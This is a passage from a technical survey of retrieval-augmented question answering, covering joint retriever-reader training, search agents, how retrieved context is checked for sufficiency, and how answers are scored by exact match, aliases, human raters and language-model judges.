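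Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, built ORQA, the first system to learn both stages together from questions and answers alone. It scores a span s in a text block b as the sum of a retrieval score and a reading score:

S(b, s, q) = S_retr(b, q) + S_read(b, s, q)

In this notation, DrQA's S_retr is 0 for the top five articles and −∞ for the rest. ORQA's S_retr is a dot product of two vectors, so the retrieval score affects which answer is chosen, and a wrong answer during training leads to corrections in both the retriever and the reader.

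An untrained retriever returns unrelated text, which gives the system almost nothing to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore pretrained it on an *inverse cloze task*, in which it has to find the passage that a given sentence came from. For example, given a sentence that compares the speed and stamina of some animals with those of horses, it has to find a passage about zebras, although the sentence never names them. The answer signal is still noisy, because a passage can contain the answer string without answering the question. When the question asks how many districts Alabama has, the answer "seven" also occurs in a passage that lists Alabama among seven states with a certain food tax, and the retriever would earn the same reward for returning that passage.

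ORQA scored 33.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 26.5% for BM25 with the same reader. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, where the question writers already knew the answers, BM25 scored higher.

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, moved joint training into the pretraining of the language model. Their model fills in missing words with the help of retrieved documents. If x is the text with gaps, y the missing words and z a document, then

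p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) p(z | x)

Training changes the relevance score of document z in proportion to

r(z) = [ p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1 ] p(z | x)

Suppose the retriever gives two documents a probability of 0.5 each, and the correct word has a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The average is 0.5, so r is +0.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second. A document rises in the ranking if it makes the correct word more likely than the average document does.

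REALM scored 40.4% on Natural Questions with the same fine-tuning setup as ORQA. Guu and colleagues then measured each component's contribution on the development questions, where ORQA scored 31.3%. Replacing only ORQA's retriever with REALM's raised this to 37.4%, replacing only its reader raised it to 35.3%, and replacing both raised it to 38.2%. The better retriever alone thus gave most of the gain. According to the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), later experiments found that REALM had not been trained enough during fine-tuning, so these figures probably understate the method's accuracy.

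The name retrieval-augmented generation comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined DPR's retriever with BART, a generative model with 400 million parameters, and trained BART and the question encoder together while leaving the passage vectors fixed. The original model has two versions:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

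RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer from each passage and then averages the results, weighted by the probability of each passage. RAG-Token takes this average separately for each token, so it can combine facts from different passages. Suppose an answer has two tokens and there are two equally likely passages, one giving the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09, and RAG-Token gives it 0.25. However, RAG-Sequence did slightly better on Natural Questions, with 44.5% against 44.1%.

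RAG-Sequence scored 44.0% on the development questions when its question encoder was trained along with the reader, and 41.2% when the retriever was frozen. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the model still answered 11.8% of those questions correctly, so a correct answer from a generative reader does not prove that retrieval worked. Its answers still depended heavily on the retrieved text. For 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, the model named 68% of the 2018 holders correctly with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, but 4% with a 2016 copy.

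Karpukhin and colleagues found no benefit from joint training. In the main text they present the jointly trained system's 39.8% exact match as worse than separate training, but in the appendix they report 39.8% for both on the development questions. They also kept the passage encoder fixed, so joint training could update only part of the retriever.

Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, trained everything, including the passage encoder. Their system, EMDR², has a Fusion-in-Decoder reader and maximises

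log p(a | q, Z) + log Σₖ p(a | q, zₖ) p(zₖ | q)

where a is the answer and Z is the set of 50 retrieved passages z₁ to z₅₀. The first term trains the reader on all the passages together. The second trains only the retriever, and rewards it for ranking highly those passages from which the reader could produce the answer alone. EMDR² scored 52.5%, while their best separately trained system of the same size scored 50.4%.

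| System | Passages read | Training | Exact match on Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with a BERT reader (2019) | 5 | Reader only | 26.5 |
| ORQA (2019) | 5 | Joint | 33.3 |
| REALM (2020) | 5 | Joint, from pretraining on | 40.4 |
| DPR (2020) | 50 | Separate | 41.5 |
| RAG-Sequence (2020) | 50 | Joint, passage vectors fixed | 44.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, large (2020) | 100 | Separate | 51.4 |
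| EMDR² (2021) | 50 | Joint | 52.5 |

The systems also differ in size and pretraining, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. The closer comparisons suggest that it adds 2 or 3 points. It also takes a lot of computation, because EMDR² has to re-encode all 21 million passages every 500 training steps. Anyone who uses a commercial model as the reader without access to its internals can't use joint training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) names RETRO and Atlas, both from 2022, as systems that extended this line of work to larger collections and general-purpose language models.

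### Agents that search and read on demand

The scores from 2018 to 2021 are out of date. The systems above retrieve once and then answer, but many current ones are *agents*, language models that decide at each step whether to search, open a text or give an answer. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026), a search combines keyword and vector rankings and returns five short snippets, and the agent has to call a separate tool to see a full passage. The retriever alone therefore no longer determines which passages the model reads in full.

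Using gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, at medium reasoning effort, this agent answered 90.8% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, 88.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 67.1% on MuSiQue. Larger models probably do better. A language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the accepted one, so these figures aren't comparable with exact-match scores.

At minimal reasoning effort, the same model scored 79.6%, 64.4% and 34.2%, partly because it often answered without opening any passage. It did this on 215 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 261 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 617 on MuSiQue. Roh and Han reran these questions with a rule that rejects an answer until the agent has opened a passage. Accuracy rose by 14.9 to 19.9 points on the rerun questions, and by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points across all questions.

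When Roh and Han automatically added the top passage to the agent's input, accuracy changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points, which suggests that more text alone does not explain the improvement. They think that choosing to open a passage matters in itself, though they don't regard this as settled. At medium effort, where the agent already read more reliably, the rule did not improve accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 and 4 points on the other two datasets, though each sample had only 100 questions.

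A model allowed to reason more may read less. When Roh and Han gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, the share of answers it gave without reading rose by 5.7 points on HotpotQA and 42.6 points on MuSiQue, and it got fewer questions right on all three datasets.

Lin and Wei (2026), in *Locate, Judge, Read*, found a similar tendency to search. They used M3DocVQA, a set of 2,441 questions about 3,368 PDF documents that include tables and figures, and divided the task between an agent that can only search and one that can only read. In an earlier version, the reading agent could also search, and it went back to searching on 66 of 76 calls. Their comparison on the full dataset used the same language model throughout.

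| Design | Token F1 | Questions with all documents found (%) | Searches per question | Reads per question | Questions with no reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then answer | 40.4 | 73.3 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Repeated search, no reading agent | 43.7 | 83.3 | 3.52 | 0 | 100 |
| One agent with all tools | 45.6 | 86.0 | 4.81 | 0.34 | 74 |
| Separate search and reading agents | 47.5 | 84.6 | 3.58 | 0.71 | 58 |

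The single agent found all the necessary documents more often than the separate agents did, but its answers were worse. The difference of 1.9 points is only a little larger than the 1.4 points that Lin and Wei treat as noise.

Evidence can also get lost between the two agents. In an earlier version, the reading agent received only the first 12,000 tokens of search results, and two searches were enough to reach that limit. The agent opened a result from a later search on only 24 of the 1,710 questions with several searches. In a replay of the searches, the fragment with the answer stayed visible for 89.4% of questions with a 12,000-token limit and 99.0% with a 30,000-token limit.

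How much a separate reading step helps depends on what the search already provides. Lin and Wei's reading agent added 9.8 points to the score on long PDF reports full of charts, but nothing on a collection of news articles without figures, where the search results already contain the text.

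## Checking what was retrieved

A wrong answer from a two-stage system is hard to interpret until someone has checked the *context*, meaning all the retrieved text the reader received. Evaluators check it with three tests. The *string test* looks for an accepted answer in the context, as answer recall at k does. The *gold-passage test* looks for a gold passage, and the *sufficiency test* asks whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. The string test takes almost no effort but is the least informative. The gold-passage test requires annotators to identify gold passages, and the sufficiency test requires a person or a capable model to read every context.

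### The answer string

The string test can accept a passage that doesn't answer the question. Suppose the question is "In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" and the accepted answer is 1911. The retriever returns a passage about the French Academy of Sciences, which voted against admitting Curie in 1911. The passage meets the test because it contains the right year, but it doesn't mention a Nobel Prize. A reader that copies "1911" from it scores a point by luck, while a reader that sensibly declines to answer scores nothing.

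Suppose the question is "How old was Marie Curie when she died?" and the accepted answer is 66. A passage that gives her dates as 7 November 1867 and 4 July 1934 is enough to work out the answer, since the years are 67 apart and she died before her birthday. But it fails the string test because "66" appears nowhere in it. Aliases cause the same problem. If the accepted answer is "Marie Curie", a passage that calls her only Maria Skłodowska will fail.

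How often the answer string misleads depends on where the text came from. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built five-passage contexts for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Three of the passages were gold passages, repeated where a question had fewer than three, and the other two were highly ranked passages without the answer. An automatic check found an accepted answer in the gold passages for every question.

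Setiawan then read the gold passages for 200 of these questions. In 176 cases, a reader could recover the answer without outside knowledge. In 16 borderline cases, the answer was present but easy to miss. In the remaining 8 (4%), the passages contained the accepted answer but did not support it. Some contradicted it, and others mentioned the right name in the wrong relation, like the year in the Curie example.

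This is close to a best case because annotators had already chosen the passages. Only one person did the labelling. The answer string was a much less reliable sign that a document supported the answer in TriviaQA, where Joshi and colleagues gathered the documents automatically, much as DrQA gathered its distantly supervised examples.

### The gold passage

The gold-passage test avoids that mistake because an annotator would not have marked the passage about the Academy's vote as support. But annotators read only a tiny part of a large collection, so the test counts an unmarked passage as a miss even if it supports the answer equally well.

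In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran four retrievers of increasing quality on 858 questions from RECOR, a dataset of conversations on subjects from law to robotics. A language model then judged whether the top five documents supported the core of the reference answer. In the table, nDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a retriever ranks relevant documents near the top.

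| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Contexts with no gold document (%) | Contexts judged insufficient (%) | No-gold contexts that contain the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, current question only | 0.18 | 72 | 45 | 28 |
| BM25, with the conversation so far | 0.44 | 35 | 18 | 45 |
| BM25, with three expanded queries | 0.55 | 23 | 8 | 68 |
| Expanded queries plus dense retrieval | 0.59 | 18 | 5 | 72 |

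Contexts without a gold document usually lacked the answer when they came from the weakest retriever, but usually contained it in another document when they came from the strongest. One question asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever found a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, yet the dataset lists the retrieved document as irrelevant.

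These labels come from a language model, which may be too lenient toward documents on the right topic. To check them, Kochergin and Konovalov gave the contexts from the first three retrievers to a small reader, Qwen3-4B. When the judge had found the answer in a context without gold documents, the reader answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 23% to 30% when the judge had not found it. With no documents, the reader answered only 1% correctly, mostly because it followed the instruction to decline, so its correct answers came from the documents. Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled 250 contexts without being told which retriever had produced them. Its labels were stricter than the first judge's but showed the same trend.

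The effect is probably larger in RECOR than in a collection like Wikipedia because the questions in a conversation are related, so a document that answers one often helps with the next. On MTRAG, a conversational dataset whose gold passages were chosen by human annotators, 23% of the weakest retriever's no-gold contexts contained the answer, compared with about 40% for the two strongest retrievers.

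The gold-passage test therefore underestimates good retrievers more than bad ones. For the strongest retriever on RECOR, evidence was missing from 18% of contexts according to the gold-passage test, but from only 5% according to the judge. An evaluator who relied on gold passages would blame the retriever for some of the reader's mistakes.

The test also errs in the other direction, though less often. The judge found no support for the answer in 59 of the 858 contexts made up of gold documents (7%). Some of these may be the judge's mistakes.

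### What counts as sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if and only if the information in it makes some answer to the question plausible. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. By this definition, a context that contains a correct passage may still be insufficient if it also contains an outdated passage that disagrees.

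For a multi-hop question, the reader may combine facts but may not invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If the context also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the reader can conclude that Bob was born there.

If a question is ambiguous, a sufficient context has to distinguish its possible meanings and answer the question for each one. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context is sufficient if it describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. If the context itself is ambiguous, it has to include other information that resolves the ambiguity. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris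 to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it shows that this Paris is in France.

The train example works only for someone who knows that no train runs from Texas to Marseille, so the definition allows some common knowledge, though it's unclear how much. One question in Joren and colleagues' data asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context includes a description of the game and the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The automatic rater labeled this context insufficient, and a person could reasonably disagree.

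The definition requires a plausible answer, not necessarily the accepted one. Joren and colleagues chose this because a system in use has no accepted answers to check against. A context can therefore be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer because its text is wrong. Setiawan created such contexts by editing gold passages. One passage names Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the edited version, which answers the question just as clearly, names Anne Archer. Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the context lacked enough information. They answered 41.6% of the questions with edited passages, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

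The retrieved text can also be right while the dataset is wrong, for example when two people share a name and the accepted answer refers to the wrong one. Readers make mistakes even when the context is sufficient and correct.

### Using a model as the judge

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question–context pairs by hand, without using the accepted answers, according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. They then tested how well automatic methods reproduced the labels. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that had to be answered first, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer each one and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

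The prompt also includes one worked example, whose question is when the publisher of a Roald Dahl booklet on railway safety ceased to exist. According to the context, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

In the table, precision is the share of contexts labelled sufficient that are actually sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the method labels sufficient.

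| Method | Needs the accepted answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String test | Yes | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.758 |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the context implies the accepted answer | Yes | 0.826 | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| FLAMe, a general-purpose rating model | No | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 0.870 | 0.885 | 0.871 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the worked example | No | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

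The string test's rates imply that 54 contexts contained the accepted answer, but 7 of these were insufficient. Of the 61 contexts without it, 15 were sufficient. On these cases, string matching rejected sufficient contexts about twice as often as it accepted insufficient ones.

The string test was right on 93 of the 115 cases and the best rater on 107, which gives 95% confidence intervals for their accuracies of roughly 73% to 87% and 87% to 96%. The rater is very probably better on cases like these, but the sample is too small to estimate the difference precisely.

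Joren and colleagues also made the cases deliberately hard, often by including text that mentions a name from the question without answering it. Ordinary search results contain more plainly off-topic passages, which should be easier for both methods. The 0.809 is therefore a poor guide to how well string matching works on a typical system's output.

The rater may also do worse on other kinds of questions. The 115 cases come from four datasets of mostly single-fact questions, but Joren and colleagues also used the rater on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It called only 44.6% of the MuSiQue contexts sufficient, even though the dataset supplies every gold paragraph. They cut the contexts at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Many MuSiQue questions may depend on a link that the paragraphs leave unstated, or the rater may be much less accurate on chains of facts, but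 we can't tell which from the 115 cases.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tests the same prompt more broadly, using a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on pairs of examples from six datasets. In each pair, one example has sufficient evidence to answer its question, and the other usually differs from it by a missing passage, a swapped passage or a changed question. The score is the share of pairs in which the rater rates the sufficient example higher, with ties counting half. For a rater that only outputs yes or no, this equals the average of its accuracy on the sufficient examples and its accuracy on the insufficient ones, so it is roughly comparable with the 0.930 above.

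GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784, with a low of 0.676 on invented news stories and a high of 0.864 on recent Wikipedia articles. It scored 0.730 on MuSiQue pairs in which both sides contain the answer string, where string matching can do no better than 0.5. Chen, Hua and Xiao also built a scorer from three small models that averaged 0.837. The scorer outputs a number instead of a verdict, so each system needs its own cut-off.

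Some of the pairs may be mislabeled, since a context missing a gold passage can still contain the answer elsewhere. Even so, a model's judgment of a hard context seems to be wrong about a fifth of the time. Such judgments may be good enough for comparing two systems over many questions, but they are a weak basis for judging a single failure.

### Questions that need several passages

For a multi-hop question, a retriever can succeed in part. Ordinary recall gives credit for this by averaging the share of the needed passages that the retriever found. *Complete-support recall* counts a question only if the retriever found all of them. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, define it as

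CSR@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Sᵢ ⊆ Eᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of passages that annotators marked as support for question i, and Eᵢ is the set of the top k passages retrieved for it. The bracketed term is 1 if every passage in Sᵢ is also in Eᵢ, and 0 otherwise. If a retriever finds one of the two needed passages for every question, its ordinary recall is 50% and its complete-support recall is 0.

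Each cell in the table gives ordinary recall, then complete-support recall, for the top five passages, both in percent. The ColBERTv2 figures come from *HippoRAG* (2024). The others come from *Read the Route* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which compares NV-Embed-v2, a dense retriever, with the paper's own system, HyperAddress. HyperAddress links passages that mention the same people or things and uses a language model's attention to decide which links to follow.

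| Retriever | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 79.3 / 59.0 | 68.2 / 37.1 | 49.2 / 16.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 94.8 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 51.1 | 69.9 / 38.9 |
| HyperAddress | 98.4 / 97.1 | 97.5 / 92.8 | 83.1 / 62.0 |

The collections held only about 6,000 to 12,000 passages, so a search over all of Wikipedia would probably give lower figures.

Finding one needed passage is much easier than finding all of them. Every HotpotQA question has two gold passages. ColBERTv2 found both for only 59.0% of questions but at least one for 99.6% (2 × 79.3 − 59.0, where 79.3% is the average share of gold passages it found per question).

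Part of the reason is that the probabilities of finding each passage multiply. A retriever that finds each needed passage with probability 0.7, independently of the others, finds both of two passages 49% of the time and all of four passages 24% of the time. NV-Embed-v2's 38.9% on MuSiQue, where questions need two to four passages, falls between these values.

The other reason is that later passages often don't resemble the question. Liu and colleagues give the example "Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die?" A passage about *Princeps Pastorum* matches the question well and identifies the author as Pope John XXIII. The pope's biography gives his place of death, but his name isn't in the question, so a retriever that compares passages with the question is unlikely to rank that biography highly. *SHREK* (2026) reports the same pattern on MuSiQue. In 32 of the 42 cases where the reader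 declined to answer, the system had found the first supporting passage but not the second.

The string test is especially misleading for the question about *Princeps Pastorum*, because many popes died in the Vatican and a biography of any of them would contain the answer.

Liao and colleagues also tested how much the missing passages matter. They took 1,000 MuSiQue questions and used a ranking model to pick five of the 20 paragraphs supplied with each. The model found 65.1% of the needed paragraphs on average, but the full set for only 313 questions. On the other 687, their reader, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task, had a token F1 of 0.33. Replacing distractors with the missing paragraphs raised the same reader's F1 to 0.61. Deleting one needed paragraph from each of the 313 complete contexts lowered F1 by 0.34.

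Complete-support recall depends on annotations, so, like the gold-passage test, it counts a question as a failure if the retriever found a different set of passages that also leads to the answer. The F1 of 0.33 without full support shows that the reader could sometimes manage without all the annotated passages, although it may have guessed or relied on its training.

### The text that reaches the reader

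All of these tests can give a false result if the evaluator applies them to the retriever's output before the system shortens the text. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) studied systems that limit how much text the reader receives. For 27% of the HotpotQA questions where the retriever had found every gold paragraph, cutting the text to fit removed the answer. The reader's F1 was 0.61 when the answer remained and 0.20 when it did not.

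Across the HotpotQA questions, recall of the gold paragraphs explained 8.5% of the variation in F1. Adding a test for whether the shortened text contained the answer string raised this to 25.7%. Some of that gain is expected, because F1 is higher when the reader produces the same string. But the gain also suggests that even a crude test on the reader's final input can be more informative than a careful test on the retriever's list.

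A high limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Liao and colleagues gave their reader all 20 MuSiQue paragraphs, 140 of 1,000 inputs were still too long and had their ends cut off. For an agent that searches and reads on demand, the text to check is the snippets it saw and the passages it opened, which can be a small part of what its searches found.

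## Scoring the answer

When a scorer rejects a correct answer to a question with sufficient context, the reader appears to have failed. The reader's apparent failure rate therefore depends partly on the scoring method.

### Right answers marked wrong

Exact match accepts only the wordings the dataset lists. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, describe a reader that answered "Tim Cook" when asked for Apple's chief executive. The only accepted answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so the reader scored zero.

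Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 493 answers that people judged correct but exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as an accepted answer. In one case the accepted answer was "1995" and the model wrote "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Another 15.0% differed from an accepted answer only in precision, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the 50th star was added to the US flag.

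A further 20.6% of the rejected answers were to questions with several valid answers, such as those that ask for a list or an example. When asked for a government monopoly in the United States, for instance, a model named the Postal Service, which was missing from the accepted answers. Other questions are ambiguous. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) point out in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that "Who has the most superbowl rings" can refer to a player, a team, or anyone including coaches. Their three raters each gave a different verdict on the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers".

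Reference answers also go out of date. One dataset from 2023 still lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers on the web for questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, the reference answer was out of date for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA.

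They also counted how often a model lost the point for giving the current answer. On Natural Questions, this happened on 9.5% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model. The highest figure, for GPT-4o mini, is hard to believe. A model can lose a point this way only if the reference is out of date, so this small model from 2024 would have needed to know the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated reference. Some of the apparent cases are probably matching errors. Outdated references are still a real problem, and they should hurt a system that searches today's Wikipedia more than one that searches a copy from the dataset's own year.

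Finally, some reference answers were wrong from the start. Natural Questions gives "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the models in Kamalloo and colleagues' study correctly answered "Mestizos". Ambiguous questions and wrong references together account for 14% of their 493 cases.

### What aliases recover

The obvious fix for the "Tim Cook" problem is to accept more names. Si and colleagues looked up each reference answer in Freebase and added every alias listed there. "Sun Life Stadium", for example, gained "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Land Shark Stadium" and several others. This raised the average number of accepted answers per question in Natural Questions from 1.74 to 13.04. For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases already included in the dataset.

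They then rescored a BERT reader that used DPR's retriever. Its exact match rose from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA, from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD. The gain was larger on datasets where more of the answers were named things. In TriviaQA, 88% of answers had an entry with aliases, compared with 32% in SQuAD.

A longer list of accepted answers could also let wrong answers through, so Si and colleagues read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset. They judged 48 correct on Natural Questions, 47 on SQuAD and all 50 on TriviaQA. Aliases caused more errors when they were used to label training passages. One SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club, and the reference answer is "the people's club". Freebase lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, but that is the club's name, not its nickname. In a sample of 50 SQuAD passages newly labeled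 through aliases, 16 were labeled incorrectly.

Adding aliases to the accepted answers is safe but improves scoring only a little. It doesn't help when the model answers in a full sentence, when it gives a date at a different precision from the reference answer, or when the question is ambiguous.

### Two early studies of human judgement

Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, measured how much human judgments of answers differ from exact-match scores. Their results are dated, since current models score far higher than the systems tested, but the gaps they found explain why the field changed its scoring.

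The 2020 EfficientQA competition limited the disk space that question answering systems could use. The organisers had three human raters judge each answer from eight systems. Each rater first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. The rater then labelled the answer "definitely correct", "possibly correct" (under some reading of the question) or "definitely incorrect". A label needed two of the three votes to be final.

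Microsoft's UnitedQA had the highest exact match, 54.0%. The raters judged 65.8% of its answers definitely correct and 78.1% at least possibly correct. Facebook's Hybrid system scored slightly lower on exact match, at 53.9%, but higher with the raters, at 67.4% and 79.9%. Among the smallest systems, one from the Korean company NAVER scored 32.1% on exact match and 42.2% with the raters, overtaking a rival that scored 33.4% and 39.4%.

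Human raters also disagree. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether the question was ambiguous. On the 51.5% of questions that Min and colleagues classed as unambiguous, raters judged 82.7% of the best system's answers definitely correct, and only the second- and third-place systems swapped ranks.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them or which were reference answers, and a third person settled the 202 disagreements. Two of the systems were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, answering closed-book. The zero-shot version was given only the question, and the few-shot version was first given 64 example questions with short answers. The researchers also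 used InstructGPT as an automatic judge.

| System | Exact match (%) | InstructGPT as judge (%) | Human judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 47.8 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Exact match ranked EMDR² first and zero-shot InstructGPT last by a wide margin, mostly because InstructGPT answered in sentences. Human judges rated zero-shot InstructGPT level with R2-D2. They ranked few-shot InstructGPT first, but its lead over EMDR² was only 8 questions out of 301, so the top place is uncertain. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23 for exact match against human judgement and 0.75 for the InstructGPT judge.

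Regular expressions work better than fixed strings for scoring because they can match several wordings at once. CuratedTREC stores its answers this way. On 444 of its questions, pattern matching gave the same ranking of systems as human judges, except for the two InstructGPT versions. Its scores were still 9.9 points too low on average.

### Wrong answers marked right

Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it can accept a right answer that the reader reached by luck, like the "1911" copied from the passage about Marie Curie and the Academy. It also scores only the answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight language models on facts that change over time, first on the answer alone and then on the answer and its date. Requiring the right date lowered performance by 21.7% on average on the Wikipedia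 questions.

Judges that read whole responses make the different mistake of accepting answers that contain unsupported claims. People rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of these contained claims that no source supported. The InstructGPT judge, the same model that had written the answers, accepted 30 of the 47, while GPT-4 accepted 9. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of a detailed answer saying that Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, which they mark wrong because the ceremony was in 1976. Even this case is debatable, because the award was for a film from 1975.

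A judge's instructions can also be too lenient. The prompt in *EnSIMem* (2026), a system that answers questions about past conversations, instructs the judge to be generous and to accept a longer answer that "touches the same topic as the gold answer". A judge that followed this literally would accept an answer about a holiday in Porto when the reference answer is a holiday in Lisbon.

### Language models as judges

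Most recent evaluations give a language model the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and ask it to judge the system's answer. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from *memory systems*, which answer questions about a user's past conversations by retrieving and reading parts of them. Two common tests of these systems are LongMemEval and LoCoMo.

In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check all 5,068 verdicts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave on the answers of 13 systems. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority 93.5% of the time. On LongMemEval its mistakes nearly cancelled out, with 18 right answers rejected and 16 wrong ones accepted. On LoCoMo it rejected 293 right answers and accepted one wrong one. It rejected "3" when the reference was "3 weddings", failed to match "last week" to a date, and rejected a correct answer when the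 system added that the text gave no exact date.

Correcting these verdicts raised the LoCoMo scores by 4 to 11 points, depending on the system. NanoMemory, a rival system, rose from 68% to 72%, and simple retrieval of 20 messages rose from 67% to 74%.

The effect on the number of errors is even larger. The judge marked about 100 of the smaller LazyMem's 314 LoCoMo answers wrong. After Yu and colleagues removed the judge's mistakes and 19 questions with wrong reference answers, 60 errors remained to attribute to the stages of the system. An evaluator who trusted the judge would have investigated about 40 failures that the system did not cause.

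A judge may tend to score answers too low or too high, and adding questions does not average out this bias. A manual review of two judges in *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of memory systems with 1,543 questions, found that POLLUX underrated 37 answers and overrated 21, while DeepSeek-R1 underrated 11 and overrated 36.

Model judges also draw on their own knowledge when grading. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade strictly against the new reference. When the replacement was a random name or term of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 37.3 points, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement was a plausible wrong answer, the drop was 13.0 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. Firmer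 instructions reduced GPT-4o's larger drop to 22.5 points.

Whether the judge follows the reference answer matters most in tests that plant false facts in the context, like Setiawan's edited passages, where the expected answer contradicts what the judge knows. An outdated reference creates the same conflict. A judge that overrides an outdated reference may accept a right answer that would otherwise be marked wrong, but the score then depends on what the judge happens to know.

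### Defective reference answers

Wrong references are common enough to change results. Yu and colleagues' 19 questions with wrong references make up 6% of their LoCoMo sample, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.4% of LoCoMo's labels are wrong.

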